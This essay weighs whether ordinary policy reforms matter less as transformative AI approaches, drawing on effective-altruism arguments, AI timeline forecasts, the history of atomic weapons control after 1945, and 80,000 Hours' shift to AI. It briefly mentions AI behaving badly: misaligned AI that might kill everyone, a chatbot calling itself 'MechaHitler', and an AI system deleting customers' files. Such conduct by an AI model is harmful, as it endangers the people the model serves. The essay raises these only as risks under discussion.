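# Whether ordinary reforms matter less as transformative AI approaches

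## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced fast enough that some researchers expect it to change society within a few years about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They call AI with effects of that size transformative AI. If it is close, other efforts to improve the world, such as work on laws, public services and other ordinary institutions, may matter less than they did. People who think so might compare this work to a volunteer tidying a beach while a tsunami comes in. The wave will undo the tidying, and the volunteer could have spent the time helping people to higher ground.

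An ordinary reform is a change to a law, agency, market or public service that would be worth making even if AI did not exist. Examples include repealing a bad shipping law, running clinical trials faster and paying for more malaria nets.

### From a warning to a ranking

People who compare AI to a tsunami do not always mean that other problems matter less. In February 2026 the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan, in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, described "people on a beach" who can see the wave and do not know whether to run, or which way. She was worried about lost jobs, AI-designed weapons and companies that may not control what they build. In the same month Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that the tsunami was close enough to see on the horizon and that people were explaining it away as "a trick of the light" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).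 He was complaining that the public and governments had not noticed what was coming. He did not suggest that anyone should stop fixing the health service, and as part of his remedy he defended a California law that makes the largest AI companies disclose their safety tests.

So a person can accept both warnings in full and still buy malaria nets. Ranking ordinary reforms lower is a further step, and fewer people take it explicitly. One commenter did so on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a constant subject, in reply to a post called *Why do futurists care about the culture war?* The post's author expects most disputes over issues such as immigration, gun rights, abortion, health care and the distribution of wealth to disappear after the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. The commenter agreed and went further, arguing that most social,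 economic and environmental problems will change so much in importance over the next decade or two that they probably no longer merit significant resources now. But in the same comment, the commenter conceded a good deal to ordinary politics by predicting that job losses will produce an electorally dominant movement against AI, able to delay the outcome by ten or twenty years.

*We're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a starker version of the argument. It argues that money and power will be useless whether everyone dies or everyone gets utopia, so their only use now is to influence which of the two happens. The author thinks there are at most about five years left to do that.

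The argument predates the AI systems that now prompt it. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives a civilisation spread across the nearby galaxies could support, and calculated that every second of delay in reaching that state loses more than a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that whether such a civilisation comes about matters far more than how soon, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could plausibly cause or prevent lasts years or decades. On his figures, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years (one per cent of a billion years is ten million). Bostrom was comparing safety with speed, and AI hardly figures in the paper. But anyone who accepts the arithmetic will find it hard to see how an ordinary reform, such as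 a better bus service, could matter as much as reducing that risk.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI into the argument and added a different point, under the heading "philosophy with a deadline". The value of a discovery lies in having it sooner than one otherwise would. If much more capable minds are on the way, a mathematician who proves a theorem today has only brought it forward by the time until those minds would have proved it. Bostrom concluded that it would be better to leave the eternal questions to our successors and work on making sure that we have good ones. This now looks prescient for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, as Todd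 (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. It is less clear whether the point carries over to laws, because people have to live under a bad law until it is changed.

Holden Karnofsky, a former grant-maker who writes about AI, supplied the slogan with his 2021 series *The Most Important Century*. The series argued that AI could automate research itself and so compress a vast amount of technological change into a short time, and that people alive now could affect how it turns out. His later overview on Cold Takes, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, lists "persistent policies and norms" among the things that may matter most, so he did not conclude that policy work is pointless. A society with strong protections for animals, for instance, might keep them through explosive technological change. But he is hesitant about this, and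 doubts that anyone can design policies today that will reliably make things better in a world so different.

### The premises

Pulled together from these sources, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive soon, within a few years or at most a couple of decades.
2. Whether its arrival goes well or badly matters far more than whether any ordinary reform succeeds.
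3. People working today can change how well it goes.
4. So few people and so little money are at work on this that one more worker or dollar still makes a real difference.
5. The people and money now devoted to ordinary reform could move to AI without losing most of their usefulness.
6. Therefore anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should move from ordinary reform to AI.

The tsunami analogy vividly supports the claims that something huge is coming and that it is coming soon, but it doesn't support the rest of the argument. A volunteer picking up litter on the beach can't stop the wave, and if they can't help anyone reach higher ground either, they have no reason to stop picking up litter.

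The premise that people can move between causes is easy to overlook, because money moves more easily than skill. A lawyer who has spent twenty years on maritime regulation cannot easily become a machine-learning researcher. Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which compares ways of doing good, makes the related point that a full comparison would need to consider how other people already allocate their money and effort, and what one's own comparative advantage is. The argument may therefore be good advice for a foundation but bad advice for a particular civil servant.

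### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The claims about size, what people can change and how few are trying correspond to three quantities that effective altruists use to compare problems. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The quantities need exact definitions because people who use "important", "solvable" and "neglected" loosely tend to confuse one with another.

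- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar, or one more worker, makes to those resources.

Defined in this way, the three multiply to give the thing a donor wants to know:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

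The share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel when the factors are multiplied. The result is the good done per extra dollar, which no single factor determines.

An invented example shows how much the result can vary. Suppose that completely solving some ordinary problem would do a million units of good, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that increasing spending by 1% would solve 0.1% of it. A donor who gives $100,000 raises spending by 1% and does 1,000 units of good. Now suppose that the AI problem is 1,000 times larger, a tenth as tractable, and already receives ten times as much money. The same $100,000 would do 10,000 units of good there, ten times as much as it would do on the ordinary problem.

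| | Good from solving it all | Share solved by 1% more money | Current yearly spending | Good done by an extra $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reform | 1 million | 0.1% | $10 million | 1,000 |
| AI, favourable guess | 1 billion | 0.01% | $100 million | 10,000 |
| AI, unfavourable guess | 1 billion | 0.001% | $200 million | 500 |

In the bottom row, AI is still 1,000 times the larger problem, but it has a hundredth of the tractability and twenty times the funding, so it ranks lower, by 2 to 1. Only two of the inputs for AI differ between the rows, one by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of two, and together they reverse the ranking. A thousandfold advantage in scale is cancelled when the disadvantages in tractability and funding multiply to a thousand.

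Spending can be counted, but tractability is mostly a guess. For AI, it depends on whether research that has not yet succeeded will succeed, and on politics that has barely begun. The high end of a reasonable estimate might well be ten times the low end. So AI may be a thousand times more important than housing policy, but that alone may not show where the next dollar should go.

The table leaves out two complications. Neglectedness falls as money arrives, so the formula applies only to the next dollar, and a cause that ranked first when a handful of people worked on it can lose its lead as more join. Tractability can also be negative, meaning that the work does harm, and a larger scale then makes the harm larger. Rethink Priorities has pointed out that people worried about AI have helped to found and fund AI companies, which may have brought the danger closer.

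### Outweighing and undercutting

The beach example contains two separate objections to the volunteer's work. The first is that the time would do more good elsewhere. This is outweighing, where AI work does more good than a reform, although the reform is worth as much as before. The second is that the wave will wash the tidy beach away. This is undercutting, where the arrival of AI lowers the value of the reform itself. The table above covers only outweighing and does not assume that AI makes the ordinary reform any less valuable.

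The distinction matters because people argue past each other without it. This happened in 2025, when Rethink Priorities published an analysis of whether short AI timelines make other work useless. The analysis dealt with undercutting and explicitly set outweighing aside. A critic objected in the comments that this missed the main argument, that AI is a big deal and so deserves priority. Clatterbuck replied that her team's question would indeed be unimportant if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but she doubted that this was true in general. The critic answered that the argument doesn't need such a strong claim. Many projects may be undercut and many may not, but in the critic's view, undercutting makes no difference to what one should do if AI work is almost always better than either kind.

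The critic is right that showing a reform keeps its value does not show that it beats the alternative. But the critic's claim requires all the premises about tractability, neglectedness and moving people to hold in nearly every case, and the bottom row of the table gives some reason to doubt that they do.

The two effects are also less separate than the exchange suggests. Another commenter proposed a moderate version of undercutting, in which AI removes 50 to 90 per cent of the expected value of other causes without making them useless. In the unfavourable case of the example, AI work does 500 units of good and the reform does 1,000. If the reform keeps only 30 per cent of its value, it does 300, less than the AI work, so partial undercutting can reverse a close comparison. AI can also make other work more valuable. In the same discussion, a defender of the analysis gave the example of rules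 that make it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. At present a would-be attacker mainly lacks knowledge, so such rules do only moderate good. If AI supplies the knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle and the rules become much more valuable. The critic's default assumption was that a good idea conceived without thinking about AI rarely looks better once AI is considered. That seems reasonable as a default, but each case still needs to be examined, and for this reason the defenders declined to replace "AI makes other work useless" with any flat discount.

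### Three ways AI might undercut a reform

Rethink Priorities sorted the claims about undercutting into three types. The most common is that AI will solve the problem. On this view, superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will cure malaria and make meat without animals, provided that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims people intended. The culture-war post applies this reasoning to every dispute on the list. The reply is that problems often persist for reasons other than a missing invention. Effective drugs for HIV exist, but people still go without them when governments cut the programmes that deliver them. Where the obstacle is a law, an interest group or a habit, someone has to explain how intelligence would remove it, especially since the interest group will have AI too. The claim also implies more than its supporters want. If aligned AI will solve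 everything, it will presumably solve the remaining problems of AI safety as well, which would undercut much of today's AI work.

The opposite fear is that misaligned AI will kill everyone and nothing done beforehand will have mattered. How much this reduces the value of a reform depends on the probability. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. At one in ten, a reform keeps nine tenths of its expected value, because it still does good if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Only someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain can dismiss ordinary work on this ground alone. For everyone else, the danger is a reason to work on AI because the stakes are high, which is again an argument that AI work outweighs ordinary reform.

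The remaining version of the argument is that AI will change the world so much and so unpredictably that no current plan will make sense afterwards, so the sensible course is to save money, keep options open and wait. Michael Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, makes a similar case from inside the animal welfare movement, though he does not recommend waiting. He criticises campaigners who assume that AI will invent cheap cultivated meat and that the farm lobby will then block it just as it would today. He writes that an AI able to do any human job would be better at campaigning and policy than any of them, and that there is no reason to expect the politics of 2026 to survive its arrival. In his view, the only plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that the world becomes radically strange. He writes that plans such as workshops to teach charity staff how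 to use AI have "an expiration date".

One of Dickens's readers objected that people who now want natural meat might go on wanting it, however good the substitutes become. Another argued that if the future really is so strange, probably nothing campaigners do now will affect it predictably, so most of the difference they can make lies in the worlds where things stay fairly normal. If there is a one in four chance that the next few decades look broadly familiar, for example, a conventional campaign keeps at least a quarter of its value, even if it would be useless otherwise. Supporters of a campaign aimed at the strange worlds would have to show that it would have any effect there. Dickens replied that he was objecting to the half-way position of predicting a revolution in technology and no change in anything else, not to traditional advocacy, which makes sense if AI is far off or too unpredictable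 to plan around.

Rethink Priorities found that all three versions of the argument assume the AI transition is a bottleneck for the whole value of the future. If so, no other work has an independent effect on what comes later, and the only thing worth doing is to make the transition go well. The conclusion that everyone should work directly on AI safety also requires assuming that only direct work helps the transition go well.

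Both parts of the bottleneck premise are open to doubt. The transition may turn out to be many separate changes, arriving at different times in hospitals, armies and farms, in which case there is no single bottleneck. If there is one, what goes into it may depend on ordinary institutions. A participant in the culture-war discussion suggested that a superintelligence aligned with the values people hold at the time, and built so that nobody can correct it afterwards, would freeze those values in place. This is an example of lock-in, a state of affairs in which laws, values or a distribution of power become very hard to change. Where lock-in is a real prospect, the state of the law when it happens matters more than it ever did. The bottleneck premise then becomes a reason to make some reforms sooner, even though it seemed to make ordinary reform pointless.

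### How soon

How much good a reform can do before the transition depends on when the transition comes. An AI timeline is a forecast of that date, and current timelines differ by more than twenty years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", is at the short end of the range of AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human research team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

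Their largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Their extrapolations from the quality of AI's research judgement, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and how much faster its staff report working then gave dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

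According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for a lesser milestone, an automated programmer, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the forecasters' timelines as only slightly shorter. The abrupt change came in November. A forecast that moves this far on one report could move again on the next, and METR's range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters describe their analysis of why the old model failed as highly preliminary, though they think errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

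A standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gives a much slower forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that most of the experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median date of 2050. Jason Lee's Korean-language comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), explains that the panel counts a system as AGI only if it outdoes the top tenth of human experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with an investor's annual report that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining any terms, so the prediction cannot be scored. The experts answered in April and May, before they could see METR's estimate or the autumn's mathematical results.

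Their recent record on capabilities is poor. Todd, who sits on the same panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. These errors are a good reason to distrust 2050 as a date for AGI.

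It is a weaker reason to expect transformative AI next year, because the term refers to changes in society, not to what a model can do in a test. The cautious forecasters have been right about those changes so far. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Once a machine can do every office job, it could take months or decades before it does those jobs across the economy, and those who regard AI as a normal technology expect a long delay. The experts on the panel seem to lean towards that view. The share who thought AI would most likely prove to be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 per cent, which sounds more like electricity than the invention of farming.

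The value of a reform that takes ten years to pay off depends almost entirely on which of these dates is right. Arrival in 2050 would leave 24 years to collect benefits under something like present conditions, while arrival in 2027 would leave almost no time, so nearly all the benefits would have to come after the transition. The early date also depends partly on politics, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would require governments and regulators able to bring it about.

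## Atomic weapons after 1945: an earlier change said to outweigh everything else

Scientists have asked governments for an international agreement on that scale before. On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a single atomic bomb, and within months many of the people who understood the weapon best were saying that controlling it mattered more than anything else in politics. Eighty years later, we can check what they got right, and what other people achieved in the meantime by carrying on with their own work.

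### What the bomb seemed to require

In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper article of October 1945, Einstein called for a world government. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found it and hand over all their military strength to it, with one person from each country drafting the constitution. He rejected a gradual approach because he thought that while the United States kept the bomb secret and moved one step at a time, the other powers would grow more suspicious and war would come closer. "We have no time to spend in this way," he wrote. He thought an atomic war might kill perhaps two-thirds of humanity, but that enough people and books would remain to rebuild civilisation.

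The following year the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the bomb project, published *One World or None*, a book of essays by Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others. It cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies. The Federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) explains that the scientists believed there was no secret to keep, because any technically advanced country could repeat their work. They also believed that no defence would be good enough once one aircraft could destroy a city. It seemed to follow that only international control could keep anyone safe.

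The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further in "The Future of Mankind", an essay published in 1950 and reprinted in *The Atlantic* in 1951. He wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: the extinction of humanity, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of all the major weapons.

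People who see so few ways out may accept desperate measures. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war in the late 1940s, with the West threatening to attack the Soviet Union unless it accepted international control. Burnham (1947), in *The Struggle for the World*, thought the only real alternatives were communist conquest of the world and an American-led order backed by atomic weapons. If Western governments had acted on either view, they might have started the war people feared.

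In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), the writer C. S. Lewis objected to the preoccupation with the bomb. He pointed out that everyone was already going to die, and wrote that if the bomb came it should find people "doing sensible and human things" such as working, teaching and bathing the children. This is good advice about fear, but Lewis did not compare the good that a teacher does with the good that a campaigner for atomic control might do, so he did not answer the claim that the campaigner's work matters more.

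### The Baruch Plan

The scientists had a practical proposal. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American bomb project, had warned during the war that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to work out what to do before other countries caught up. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the board, and Oppenheimer did most of the writing.

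*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the weakness of inspection. If countries promised not to build bombs but kept their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to tell peaceful work from preparations for war. The report proposed instead to put all dangerous activities under an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee research and production plants, and license countries to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Any country running its own mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

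President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. The board had left out punishments to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added them and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards.

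Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and give up its veto while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly arming. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the negotiations that followed as a debate in name only. At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

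Oppenheimer thought that his own government shared the blame. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes his criticism of American leaders for relying on UN forums when they should have approached Moscow directly at the highest level, and for preaching openness while guarding their secrets. A softer plan might have been better received, but it is hard to believe that it would have worked. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his files which show that he agreed to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal after the Americans had criticised its absence. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

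The problem was enormous and urgent, and some of the most capable people alive were working on it. But the solution they wanted was almost certainly out of reach, because more physicists or money would not have changed Stalin's mind.

### What waiting would have cost

The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the bomb, came to think that building houses or hospitals was pointless, though Einstein and Russell did not tell anyone to stop. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, he recalled sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and working out how much of the city a Hiroshima bomb would flatten. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy. By 1975 he had been wrong for thirty years, and he was glad that the builders had ignored people like him.

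The builders would have been right even if the danger had been very great. A bridge built to last fifty years, with a 3 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by war, would still give about 25 years of service on average. At 10 per cent a year, it would give about nine. Someone who accepted Feynman's fears could therefore still build anything that repaid its cost within a few years.

Meanwhile, governments were making larger investments. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that this aid was too small to explain Europe's recovery through investment alone, and that the plan did more good by pushing governments towards stable money and freer markets. The evidence is firmer for one small part of the plan, which sent Italian managers to American factories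 to learn how to run their own. Michela Giorcelli (2019) compared their companies with others that had applied but missed out when the United States cut the budget. The companies that took part had higher sales and productivity for at least fifteen years.

Britain's National Health Service opened in July 1948 and supplied about five million pairs of spectacles in its first year. In England and Wales, deaths before the first birthday fell from about 34 per thousand babies in 1948 to about 22 in 1960. The rate had been falling before the service existed, and new drugs would have lowered it anyway, so the service accounts for only part of the decline. Its effect on eyesight is easier to judge, because it enabled people who could not afford spectacles in 1947 to see properly in 1949.

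The World Health Organization, also founded in 1948, took much longer to achieve its greatest success. In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister proposed that it eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American ran the intensified campaign. Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Anyone who judged the organisation in 1948 by what it could do before the next war would have missed most of its value.

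The atomic problem has never been solved, so if the people behind these reforms had waited for a solution, the reforms would not have happened. It is also unclear what they could have done about the problem. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who created the health service, had no influence over Stalin. Acheson did work on both kinds of problem, helping to prepare the Marshall Plan a year after his atomic report. The plan also had mixed effects on the atomic rivalry. It made western Europe more stable, but Stalin saw it as a threat and forbade Poland and Czechoslovakia to take part, which deepened the division of the continent.

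### What survival can show

None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by the end of the century. In a 1961 book, he also called nuclear war highly likely within ten years unless governments did something radical. Curnow (2002) observes in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'* that they did nothing radical and the war did not happen. The physicists' technical forecasts were better. One physicist foresaw cruise missiles and the difficulty of shooting missiles down. But none of the contributors to *One World or None* foresaw the Cold War, in which two hostile blocs each held back for fear of the other's retaliation.

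Eighty years without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 10 per cent every year, the odds against avoiding one for that long would have been more than 4,000 to 1, so Russell's worst fears do look exaggerated. But a yearly chance of 1 per cent would have left a 45 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, so the world would have been only slightly lucky. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would have left a 92 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

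Survival is an even poorer guide to the risk of extinction. People who look back always find that humanity survived, however great the risk was, because nobody would be here to look back if everyone had died. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The gap matters less for nuclear war in general, because most such wars would have left survivors. If Einstein was right that a third of humanity would live through one, plenty of people would have been left to record it.

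The near misses give some information that the absence of war cannot. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm.

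Historians disagree about how close each incident came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Someone caught the mistake each time, but it would be rash to put the risk as low as 0.1 per cent a year when catching it depended so much on the judgement of a few tired officers.

Diplomacy also reduced the danger, though through the small steps that Einstein had thought too slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency, set up in 1957, was a weaker version of the authority that Oppenheimer had wanted. It inspects nuclear materials but does not own the mines. The programme that led to it did serious harm, because, as Summerscales recounts, some countries used nuclear help meant for peaceful purposes to build weapons. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today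 nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably deserves some of the credit, along with American and Soviet pressure on their allies.

Arms control did not prevent the arms race. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and still has about 12,000. But satellites and earthquake sensors gradually let each side monitor the other without sending inspectors. This removed part of the obstacle that had defeated the Baruch Plan, and diplomats could reach agreements that had been impossible in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty. These gains are not permanent. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

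### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The bomb threatened ordinary reforms only because it could destroy them. If war did not come, a hospital was worth as much as it would have been without the bomb. Nuclear weapons could not do nurses' work or cure smallpox, so they gave nobody a reason to put off training nurses or fighting the disease. AI can do research and replace labour, so even if nothing goes wrong, it could make a reform obsolete or far more useful. The history of the bomb is therefore of little help in judging the claim that AI will solve other problems by itself.

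Atomic power did raise some hopes of that kind. The New Republic's *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945) argued in reply that it would not automatically create abundance. It said that industrial countries had already known before the war how to produce enough to abolish poverty, but had failed to distribute it. The point about distribution may well apply to AI too, although an AI system, unlike a power station, might design a better way to distribute goods.

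Governments could also keep the peace by leaving their bombs unused, and fear of retaliation gave each a strong reason to do so. That fear helped to prevent nuclear war, but mutual fear may not slow the spread of AI, because companies profit from everyday use of their systems and a country that holds back may fall behind others.

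## 80,000 Hours moves its effort to AI

80,000 Hours, a charity named after the number of hours in a typical working life, gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their jobs. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011, and for most of its history it covered many problems, from malaria and factory farming to nuclear war. In March 2025 its staff announced that they would put their effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of AGI. They were applying to their own work an argument similar to the one physicists in 1945 had mostly used to urge governments to change course.

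### What the staff decided

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published in April 2025, explains why the staff shifted their effort towards AI. They had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, and still did, but had kept writing about other problems. They thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought that people still had a chance to influence it before laws and norms settled, and that few were trying.

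80,000 Hours more or less stopped writing new articles on subjects with no bearing on AI, and stopped looking into careers in other fields. It also did less to build up the effective altruism movement. The old articles stayed online, though less prominently, and the job board still listed work on other problems, but with a higher bar for inclusion. Adding a vacancy at a malaria charity takes little time away from AI vacancies, while a writer who spends a month on malaria cannot spend it on AI. Staff judge work by how much it helps AI go better, so they still cover some other subjects, such as engineered pandemics, which AI could make more likely.

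Staff at 80,000 Hours argued that their own next hour of work would do the most good if spent on AI. They did not claim that AI would wipe out the benefits of malaria nets, or that everyone trying to do the most good should switch. When readers of the announcement objected, staff replied that it was "incredibly valuable" for other people to go on relieving existing suffering. Switching was also easier for them than for most people, because a careers adviser who learns about AI can go on giving careers advice.

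### How it has gone

80,000 Hours has grown to 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* for the end of 2025. Staff surveyed 91 organisations that recruit through the job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about a fifth of the best candidates. It was also sending more weak candidates than in 2024, although the typical organisation was as satisfied as before. A video about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" had more than three million views. Website visits fell and the newsletter grew more slowly, which staff attributed to spending less on marketing. *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler, 2026) advertised eight more positions in May 2026.

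Whether the decision was right depends on what the people in those jobs achieve and what they would have done otherwise, which these figures don't measure. The board also still fills posts outside AI, so the 181 placements are not 181 new AI safety workers. The change was less complete than its critics feared. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems.

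### Is AI risk still neglected?

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) argued that AI risk is neglected because "only a few thousand people" work on it, compared with millions on conventional social issues. This compares one problem with all the others combined. A single reform, such as changing a shipping law, may have a dozen people working on it full time, which would make it far more neglected than AI risk by head count.

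The AI safety workforce is also growing quickly. Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. One extra person enlarged the field by 0.25% in 2022. If the field now has 3,000 people, one more enlarges it by about 0.03%, so other things being equal, someone who joins today would do about an eighth as much good as someone who joined in 2022. The direction is clear, but the fraction is rough because the 3,000 figure comes from a different source, which probably did not count the same jobs as McAleese.

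Money is harder to count, because AI companies do not cleanly separate safety from other research. Rough estimates put charitable spending on AI safety at about $100 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Governments now fund it too, and Britain's AI Security Institute alone has had a budget of roughly £66 million a year. By comparison, the ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to limiting climate change in 2023. Even if charitable spending on AI safety has grown tenfold since 2024, it is probably about a tenth of what climate change receives from donors.

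The gap between safety spending and the AI industry's spending is much wider. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin put the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion, which would be 600 times a safety budget of $1 billion. Neglectedness depends on what the world spends on solving a problem, so such ratios are not proof of neglect, though people often cite them that way. Spending on data centres is better evidence that the problem is urgent. It may even be evidence that safety work is less tractable, since companies with $600 billion at stake will resist anything that slows them down. Companies also have a reason of their own to pay for some safety work, because customers do not want a system that deletes their files.

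Public attention grew faster than staff or money in the autumn of 2026. In September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. A Chapman University survey, covered in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), found that Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change.

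Wiblin (2026) accepts in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in late November, that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but says that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. A year earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

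The surge in public concern has weakened the case for some kinds of AI work more than others. Videos warning Americans that AI might be dangerous now tell most of them something they already believe, and 80,000 Hours has put a good deal of its effort into videos. There are still few researchers working on how to check an AI system's aims. Public concern may help people who draft laws, because politicians are more willing to listen.

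### Whether more effort would solve much

Nobody can directly measure how much of the AI problem extra effort would solve. Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that this uncertainty matters less than it seems, because the tractability of most problems falls within about a hundredfold range. The scale of problems can differ by factors of thousands or millions, so if Kwa is right, a large enough difference in scale will usually decide which problem should come first.

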